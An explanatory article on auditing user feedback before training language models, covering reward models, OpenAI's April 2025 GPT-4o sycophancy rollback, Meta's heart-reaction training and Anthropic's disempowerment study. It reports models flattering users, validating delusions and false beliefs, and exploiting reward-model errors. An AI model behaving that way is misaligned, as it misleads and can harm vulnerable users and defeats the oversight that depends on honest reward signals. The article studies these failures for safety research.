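# Auditing user feedback data before using it to train language models

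## What user feedback is and what an audit checks

User feedback is evidence about the quality of a language model's answers that comes from the people who use the product. It includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, votes between two answers, and behaviour such as rephrasing a request or giving up on it. Companies use this evidence to compare models, and some also train on it, which makes later models produce more of whatever users rewarded. Auditing feedback data means trying to find out, before training, what users rewarded and whether models should produce more of it. The subject drew attention in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and withdrew it within days. Thumbs ratings were among the signals used to train the update.

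### How feedback enters training

Developers first pre-train a language model by having it predict the next word across a very large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. It learns to do so in post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and it adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the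 relative importance OpenAI gives each one shapes the resulting model.

User feedback can enter this process in three ways. The simplest is to select examples for the model to imitate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each prompt from real traffic, the team generated several candidate answers, scored them, and added the best one to the fine-tuning set if its score cleared a threshold. Two of the scoring models predicted user behaviour, one whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and the other whether they would react with a thumbs-up.

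Feedback can also be used in training as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label that shows which one somebody preferred. ChatGPT collects such labels by occasionally showing a user two responses and asking for a choice. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

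The remaining route is to train a reward model on the feedback. This model scores answers, and developers use the scores to steer reinforcement learning. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta from the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. They labelled a million responses by whether they had received a heart, trained a model to predict the heart, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than a version trained without that signal, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the team optimized too strongly, the chatbot began to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

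### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a click, a star rating or a vote. Implicit feedback is a judgement that someone else infers from what the user did. Both can occur in one conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to cut a recipe for six down to four, and the chatbot returns quantities for three. The user types "No, I wanted it for four people", which is implicit feedback on the first answer. The chatbot corrects itself and the user clicks the thumbs-up, which is explicit feedback on the second answer. A company that stores only the clicks will count this conversation as a success and have no record of the first answer's error.

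Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback that users give in conversation into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, pointing out an error without saying how to fix it, asking for a clarification that the answer should have contained, and thanks or praise. They also suggest that a rephrased request can yield a preference pair, assuming the second answer was better than the first, but someone has to check that assumption.

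Papers use "explicit" and "implicit" differently, which can mislead anyone who combines datasets. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a remark like "that's wrong" explicit and use "implicit" only for silent behaviour such as moving on to the next question, while Han and colleagues call a heart reaction implicit even though the user gives it deliberately.

Missing feedback is harder to interpret than recorded feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the example of copying an answer, which it treats as something a user does only if they like the answer and also act on it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like an answer, and one in ten of those 600 copies it. The log shows 60 copies and 940 non-copies, but 540 of the non-copies come from satisfied users. The probability that a given reaction leaves a record is its propensity (here one in ten), and a dataset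 that equates "no signal" with "disliked" ignores it. The hearts at Meta are an extreme case, since only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive one. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts in their training data to 10 per cent, but every message without a heart still counted as a zero.

### Users and paid annotators

Most published methods for training on human preferences were developed around hired raters. Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that the buyer of the ratings and the vendor first agree on long instructions with priorities and corner cases. Users get no instructions, so a thumbs-up can mean "correct", "funny" or "thanks, bye", depending on the person.

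A company also cannot supervise its users the way it supervises paid annotators. It can give annotators golden questions, whose right answers are already known, or give them the same item twice and check for contradictions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that neither method works on users, because the platform does not choose what they ask and cannot make them judge anything again. Expert review of each unique conversation would cost too much, and users lose nothing by clicking at random.

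Unlike an annotator, the user also has a stake in the answer. An annotator can consider whether a refusal was right, but a user who is refused goes without what they wanted. Han and colleagues saw the effect in their heart model, which sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom react warmly to being turned down. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so the team relied on the separate safety score to limit the bias.

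The user has usually written the prompt too, so they may be judging how well the response treated their own opinion, plan or poem. Lambert lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should label answers to their own prompts at all, given the risk of flattery.

There are also good reasons to prefer feedback from users to that of hired annotators. Only the person who wrote a request knows what it was for, and Cai and Li add that prompts now cover subjects that annotators may not know. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements reflect priorities set by researchers, which may differ from those of everyday users. Meta's two teams made different choices. One used hearts directly in the chatbot's reinforcement learning, while Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' comparisons as their main reward because they found that user signals stayed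 noisy after extensive filtering. They used the predictions of user behaviour only to select examples for imitation, and they describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

### From votes to scores

To train a reward model on preference pairs, developers need a rule that connects votes with numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

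P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and a and b are two answers to it. The reward model is r, which gives each answer a number. The sign ≻ stands for "beats", so the left-hand side is the probability that a person picks a over b. The sigmoid function σ turns any difference between scores into a value between 0 and 1, and e is the constant 2.718. If answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 1.0, then

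P(a ≻ b | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73

Training adjusts r to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each vote carries a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the user's choice. At the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for a and 1.31 for a vote for b. Suppose that a is a flattering answer, b is a frank one, and 73 out of 100 users choose a. The best fit puts the flattering answer one point ahead, whether users chose it because it was clearer or because they enjoyed the compliment.

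The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the result. Scores that come from pairs can therefore be compared between answers to the same prompt, but not across prompts. A thumbs-up or a heart applies to a single answer, so there is no second score to subtract. For those signals, both Meta teams trained classifiers that estimate the probability of the click directly.

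### Sycophancy and harmful amplification

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower, measurable definition, which is the average degree to which a model's answers endorse a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt. The paper notes that other researchers also count emotional validation, reluctance to push back, and excessive praise. An audit that tests only for agreement with false factual claims will miss a model that overpraises users' business plans.

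Harmful amplification occurs when training on feedback makes a harmful behaviour more common because the feedback favours it. If a model endorses users' false beliefs in 20 per cent of cases before training and 35 per cent afterwards, and the feedback rewarded such endorsement, the training has amplified it. A model that stays at 20 per cent still has a fault, but the feedback did not worsen it. Shapira and colleagues attribute amplification to the reward. Optimization can strengthen a bias in the scores but does not create one, and when the scores come from human preferences, a systematic bias in them comes from the people who voted. The feedback is therefore a sensible place to look for the cause. Sycophancy is the best-studied example, but the low scores for proper refusals at Meta would lead to another, a model that complies when it should decline.

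### What makes a check an audit

In an audit, unlike a look through the data, someone records what they measured, what threshold counts as a failure, and what they will do about the result. They can use the data as they stand, repair them by correcting or removing faulty records, reweight them so that some records count for less, or discard them. Some of the limits that Nie and colleagues set for their training data are thresholds of this kind: no single AI character may supply more than 3 per cent of the conversations, and at least 10 per cent must be opening turns.

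Teams often find the right threshold only after a failure. The reward model scored answers from the twelfth version of Meta's character model above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user traffic. On internal traffic the win rate was 43.7 per cent, and in the live test one of the two measures of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and from then on it kept the win rate below 65 per cent. This check can only be run after the language model has been trained.

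An auditor of feedback data has four questions to answer:

- What does the feedback reward?
- Whose feedback is it?
- What would training on it amplify?
- Did the people who gave it permit this use?

A dataset can pass one of an audit's checks and fail another. At Meta, heart reactions are concentrated in conversations that involve emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Even if every heart were sincere and came from a representative group of willing users, training on the data would still reward warm goodbyes. Permission is a separate check because no statistical correction can supply it afterwards.

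### Where the check can take place

Feedback can be checked as early as collection. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and measuring how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If careful judges would pick it 70 per cent of the time, a fully attentive user should pick it about 70 per cent of the time, a half-attentive user about 60, and a user who clicks at random about 50. The company then keeps only the votes of users above a chosen level of attentiveness. The simplest version assumes that careful judges would prefer the stronger model equally often on every user's prompts, so a careful user with unusual needs can look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users first in such cases.

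The rules for recording feedback also need auditing. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, converts users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model gave a tool an invalid command. An invalid command on a hard task could therefore never receive a bad score, and training made such commands more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed the data by counting these examples as failures.

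Once a dataset is complete, an auditor can examine the answers and their labels together. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) did this for a widely used public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Its authors believe it was the first external audit of a preference dataset. Earlier audits had covered web text, where toxic passages appear by accident. Preference data for safety training include such passages deliberately, so counting them reveals little unless the auditor also knows which answers were chosen. Nie and colleagues ran a routine comparison of length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases such as "I feel like" in chosen and rejected answers, to find features that were correlated with being chosen but were not the reason for the choice.

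The reward model is the last thing an audit can check before the language model changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searched 50 pairs of answers for features that could explain one reward model's scores, and found six suspected biases. It then fine-tuned three reward models on data made to counter such biases, and all three improved on two benchmarks for reward-model bias. Accuracy alone is a poor test of a reward model. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but Han and colleagues still warn against relying on it without other checks, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

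*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that standard benchmarks, which score a fixed set of answers, can give identical results when correcting a bias improves the trained model and when the same correction makes it worse. The outcome depends on which answers the language model tends to produce at the start of training, and a fixed test set contains no information about that. To predict the effect of training, an auditor needs at least scores for answers from the model that the company is about to train.

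## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two reports on the failed GPT-4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and came out in the week of the rollback. The second, a longer report, followed on 2 May 2025. It describes ChatGPT's post-training and the checks that OpenAI ran before the release, and explains why none of them stopped the release.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI started the roll-out on 24 April and completed it the next day. Complaints came at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more worrying case, described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT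 answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

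The model had learned its sycophancy in training, and the new prompt was a stopgap, but the change briefly led observers to blame the old prompt. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the two. The old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", which the new one replaced with a warning against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Observers suspected the old wording because an OpenAI employee had just written that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the wording was not the cause, and other observers reported that the phrase was much older than the update.

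The version OpenAI restored in the rollback was also flawed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times that it dated from late March. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised on X as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

### How thumbs ratings entered the reward

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour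 agreeable answers.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted average of two signals, and that w is the weight on thumbs:

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

The main signal might score a frank answer to some prompt at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w = 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At w = 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips at w = 1/3, although neither signal has become worse. If two separate changes to the training each move 0.2 of the weight from the main signal to signals like the thumbs signal, either change passes a test on its own. The model learns to flatter only when developers combine them.

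OpenAI did not disclose the weight it actually gave to user ratings. Its reports also leave out how many ratings it used, which users and conversations they came from, how it turned clicks into scores, and what the primary signal measures. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that teams inside the company reached a firmer conclusion. After examining what went into the update, those teams found that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that finding without the undisclosed figures.

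It is also unclear whether OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was new. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But the first report describes them as one of the signals OpenAI generally uses to teach its models to apply its behavioural guidelines. The word "additional" in the second report could mean a new kind of data or a new way of using old data. If thumbs ratings first entered the reward in April, they can't explain why the March version was already too sycophantic, and the primary signal was a weaker check than OpenAI's account suggests.

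### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The update generally did well on them. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, was under way but was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

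The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress over time. Lavish praise for a well-meaning user's bad plan doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

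Expert testers came closest to catching the fault. These experienced model designers talk with each candidate model at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's report, sycophancy was not an explicit item in this testing, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, and a team member said the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

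OpenAI therefore had to choose between the testers' impressions and the metrics, and released the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It has since called this "the wrong call". Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, attributes the failure to measurement, arguing that OpenAI had no signal that would show the model was behaving strangely. This is true of the automated tests, but the testers did provide such a signal, and OpenAI had no rule that let their impressions outweigh a good score.

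### Why the A/B test could not expose the bias

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidates for the April update this way and chose one known internally as HH. Users had preferred HH's answers and had been more likely to return to it daily.

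The A/B test relied on the same kind of approval as the training signal. Suppose that users reward flattery with a thumbs-up. A model trained on those clicks learns to flatter, and when OpenAI shows it to other users, they reward the flattery too. Ratings would also rise if the model had instead become more useful, so the test can show that training increased thumbs-up clicks, but not whether users had good reason for them.

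More participants would not have helped, because a larger sample of biased judgements gives a more precise estimate of the same biased quantity. The other two measures had little independence from this bias. A side-by-side vote is also an on-the-spot judgement by the person being flattered. Daily return covers a longer period, but people may come back to a chatbot because it praises them. OpenAI conceded in its first report that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

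Meta measured helpfulness and safety separately in its live test of heart reactions, so it could see what got worse as hearts increased. OpenAI had no such second measurement in its A/B test. It could have taken a random sample of answers from both versions of the model and counted how many flattered the user, regardless of how users had rated them.

Users eventually exposed the problem through written complaints and screenshots. A complaint gives a reason, such as "it praised an idea that I made up as a joke", and a reader can judge whether the reason is good. Click totals don't include that information. The people who complained loudest were probably not typical users, so their reaction does not prove that most people disliked the model. The A/B result may have accurately measured what the average participant enjoyed.

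### Whether to train on thumbs ratings at all

OpenAI says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that the company is responsible for interpreting them correctly. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. On this view, OpenAI made mistakes in how it weighted the feedback and oversaw its use.

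Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the second report but called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways this can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the reward should never come from users. A model can exploit a flawed maths test by producing wrong answers that pass, but when it exploits users' approval it learns to manipulate people. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models, though targeted fixes might bring small improvements.

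OpenAI defends the signal with the example of a thumbs-down, while Lowe warns about the thumbs-up, so they are partly discussing different clicks. A company could ignore the thumbs-up and penalize only answers that users disliked, but the data would still be biased, because people also click thumbs-down when a correct answer contradicts them. The company would still have to check whether each complaint was justified.

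In one of its tests, OpenAI now uses users' complaints to choose which prompts to examine and a separate model to decide whether the answers are wrong. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety document that accompanies a model's release), describes a set of conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The new model answers the same prompts, and a second model with web access checks its claims. This works for factual errors because the second model can check them against outside sources, but it's harder to apply to praise for a business plan.

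The April update cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. To measure that effect, it would have to train the same update without the signal and with it at several weights, then compare how often each version flatters users. The incident does undermine the assumption that a helpful signal remains helpful at any weight and in any combination.

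### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Most of OpenAI's promises concerned checks on the finished model. The company said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to expert testing and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
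- offer some users an opt-in trial before release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Only one promise dealt directly with the feedback data. In its first report, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how. It also said it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

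OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. It was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The April test lacked this kind of direct measurement of the answers. The card does not say whether the scorer used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the model may have learned to satisfy that scorer, in which case the figures would overstate the improvement.

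Meanwhile OpenAI continued to train on users' behaviour. GPT-5 includes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI trains it on signals that include users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer after users found it too formal. According to a user who quotes the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI said it would add touches like "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The same user complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. The result of such a test depends on whether it counts stock compliments as sycophancy.

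By 2026 OpenAI was using live tests to look for some other harmful behaviours. In August, 90.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm met OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7 per cent for its predecessor. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. Neither the GPT-5.6 Sol system card nor the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a section on sycophancy in its contents, although both include tests on mental health. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests internally, but outsiders cannot use these cards to track scores from GPT-5 onwards.

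*Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing an audit of a reward signal. It traces a harmless habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Investigators compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, answers with creature words scored higher on the reward for the Nerdy personality. The habit had also spread to conversations without that personality, and developers had reused some of the model's answers as examples for later models to imitate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same habit.

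OpenAI could have used the same comparison to test the thumbs signal before the April update, by sorting several answers to one prompt into flattering and frank ones and checking which group the signal scored higher. It does not appear to have published such a test.

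## Claude's thumbs ratings and conversations that may harm the user

Anthropic has published a study of Claude's thumbs ratings that other companies could use as a model for an audit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers to find rated Claude.ai conversations that might harm the user, then compared their share of thumbs-up with that of the other rated conversations. The method needs only the ratings, the conversations they belong to and a definition of harm. The researchers, half of them from Anthropic, also published their classifier prompts.

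### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues call this harm disempowerment. A conversation disempowers a user if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It could distort their value judgement by pressing them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or it could distort their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

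A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm. It compares this to the potential for harm that even a good doctor has, because a doctor controls a patient's access to treatment and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The classifiers grade potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. For actions, a user often asking what to do about significant decisions is moderate, and a user handing over decisions in many areas of life is severe.

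A conversation counts as showing actual harm only if it contains some evidence that the harm occurred. For example, the user might act on a false belief, or send a message that Claude drafted and then come back and write "it wasn't me". Counts of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Potential for harm is a broad category that can include good answers. If someone asks Claude to script a difficult talk with their sister and is glad of the result, the conversation may count as potential harm to actions. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself, and that high ratings for such conversations could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

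### How classifiers rated the conversations

The team used Clio, an Anthropic tool, to study ordinary conversations without having staff read them. Language models process the conversations, and researchers see only counts and summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on the three kinds of harm and on four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. It also checked for signs of actual harm where the potential for harm was moderate or severe.

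Opus then wrote short descriptions of what happened, an algorithm grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone. One summary describes users who suspected relatives, colleagues or intelligence services of persecuting them. Claude had treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

To validate the grades, a human labeller scored 50 English-language conversations from the thumbs data on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. The team chose the conversations so that severe cases were well represented. Opus gave the same grade as the labeller 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases. The analysis of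 ratings also draws its dividing line between mild and moderate, so an error of one level can put a conversation in the wrong group.

The team tested the screening step by running the full classifiers on 5,000 rated conversations, including those Haiku would have removed. Haiku would have removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. This test measures agreement between two models, so it cannot reveal cases that both missed.

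The team tested the classifiers for actual harm much less. It adjusted the prompts until the results matched its own judgement on a handful of real examples involving beliefs and actions. It found no real examples involving value judgements to test on.

### How common the harms were in ordinary traffic

The study's estimates of prevalence come from 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, of which 110,233 passed the screening. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for harm to beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for harm to value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for harm to actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The classifiers detected actual harm to beliefs in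 0.048 per cent of conversations, to actions in 0.018 per cent and to value judgements in none.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Anthropic's post about the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, suspected that false alarms alone could exceed rates this low. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 conversations in a million are truly severe, and that the classifier finds them all but also flags one harmless conversation in 2,000. It will flag about 800 conversations, or 1 in 1,250, and about 500 of them will be harmless. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule this out, because even a classifier that graded all 50 correctly could have an error rate of nearly 6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their rates as high-precision estimates.

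### Approval in the rated conversations

To study approval and trends over time, the team used a different sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so this sample could cover a longer period. It contains about 42,900 conversations from each month except the last, which is incomplete. Because users chose what to rate, the sample can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

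The positivity rate was 79.8 per cent across the whole sample. It was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, in all three categories (beliefs, value judgements and actions). The team considered adjusting for topic but found the same pattern across topics. If users had noticed and disliked what Claude was doing in these conversations, their ratings should have been lower. Sharma and colleagues conclude that training on such ratings could create problematic incentives.

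Potential for harm also became more common among rated conversations, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. The timing matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took months, and a new model's behaviour would have changed the figures at once. Instead, fewer people may have complained about failed code as Claude got better at programming, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. That cannot be the whole explanation, because potential for harm also increased within the topics where it was most common.

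### Whether users preferred the harmful answers

A positivity rate above the baseline does not prove that users liked the harmful part of a conversation. Part of the gap could come from timing. Positivity rates rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and potential for harm became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of the flagged conversations comes from months when users rated conversations in general more positively. If such conversations had been three times as common from June to October 2025 as in the months before, and users had rated them exactly like all others in each month, their pooled positivity rate would still have been about 81.1 per cent, 1.3 points above the baseline. An auditor can remove this effect by comparing conversations only with others from the same month.

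The definition of harm may also produce some of the gap. The grading instructions for beliefs treat user pushback as a sign of lower severity and describe severe cases as ones where the user rarely objects. The screening instructions list unusually strong gratitude as a warning sign. People who object to an answer are presumably more likely to give it a thumbs-down, so a classifier that follows these instructions tends to put conversations with satisfied users in the harmful group. A cleaner method would be to grade Claude's answers without the user's reactions and look at the ratings only afterwards.

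Users also rate a single message, whereas the classifiers graded the whole conversation up to that point, and severe cases often ran to dozens of exchanges. Someone might receive thirty replies that confirm a conspiracy theory, then ask for help wording an email and click thumbs-up because the email was good. Training on that click would reward the email, but the study would count it as approval of a harmful conversation.

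Users also decide whether to rate at all. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users liked a conversation and 400 did not, and that 5 per cent of the satisfied users click but only 2 per cent of the dissatisfied ones do. The log will contain 30 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, so 79 per cent of the ratings are positive, although only 60 per cent of users were satisfied. If these click rates were the same for every kind of conversation, the ratings would overstate satisfaction everywhere but still rank the kinds correctly. But the rates may well differ, since a person whom Claude has comforted through a breakup may be more eager to click thumbs-up than a programmer whose code now runs.

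The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulating them might approve of any warm and detailed reply, including one that pointed out how little Claude knows about the partner. In that case, the user would rate the harmful reply highly, but no higher than the careful one.

Sharma and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of preference in the popularity of topics. Mental health conversations, for example, made up a larger share of ratings in months when they had more potential for harm, with a correlation of 0.92. In software development the correlation was −0.92. With only about 14 monthly points, any two quantities that rose during the year will correlate strongly, whether or not one caused the other. The team also points out that a topic could gain share because users dislike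 the potentially harmful behaviour less there than elsewhere, even if they dislike it everywhere.

### Testing a reward model directly

Finding out what training would encourage requires comparing answers to the same prompt. The team did this with a reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a harmful reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The team then had Haiku 4.5 answer each one ten times under instructions that encouraged harmful replies, and kept the 360 conversations that most reliably produced them.

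Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 prompts, and Opus judged whether each answer supported the harm. The team then applied best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N simulates stronger optimization. Suppose 40 per cent of the answers to a prompt are harmful. If the rewards are unrelated to harm, the selected answer will be harmful about 40 per cent of the time at any N. If harmful answers always received higher rewards, the selected answer would be harmful 87 per cent of the time at N = 4, since a harmless one would be selected only if all four were harmless (1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87). If harmless answers always received higher rewards, the selected answer would be harmful less than 3 per cent of the time (0.4⁴ = 0.026).

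With Anthropic's reward model, the share of harmful winners did not change substantially as N increased to 32, so optimizing for the reward would have neither amplified nor reduced the harm much on these prompts. The prompts were artificial and the team had selected them for difficulty, so the result does not show how often harmful responses would win in real use.

A flat average can also hide preferences on individual prompts. In one published example, a user who is hungry, tired and behind on a report asks Claude to "just decide for me". An answer that ordered the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes scored 0.838, while one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. In another, a parent asks what to do during a toddler's tantrum. Both answers recommended keeping to the limit on television, but the more commanding one scored 1.246 and the other 0.559. It's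 debatable whether either commanding answer would harm anyone. The team also found that its grader sometimes distinguished between answers with no apparent difference, or with identical advice apart from a phrase like "you know best".

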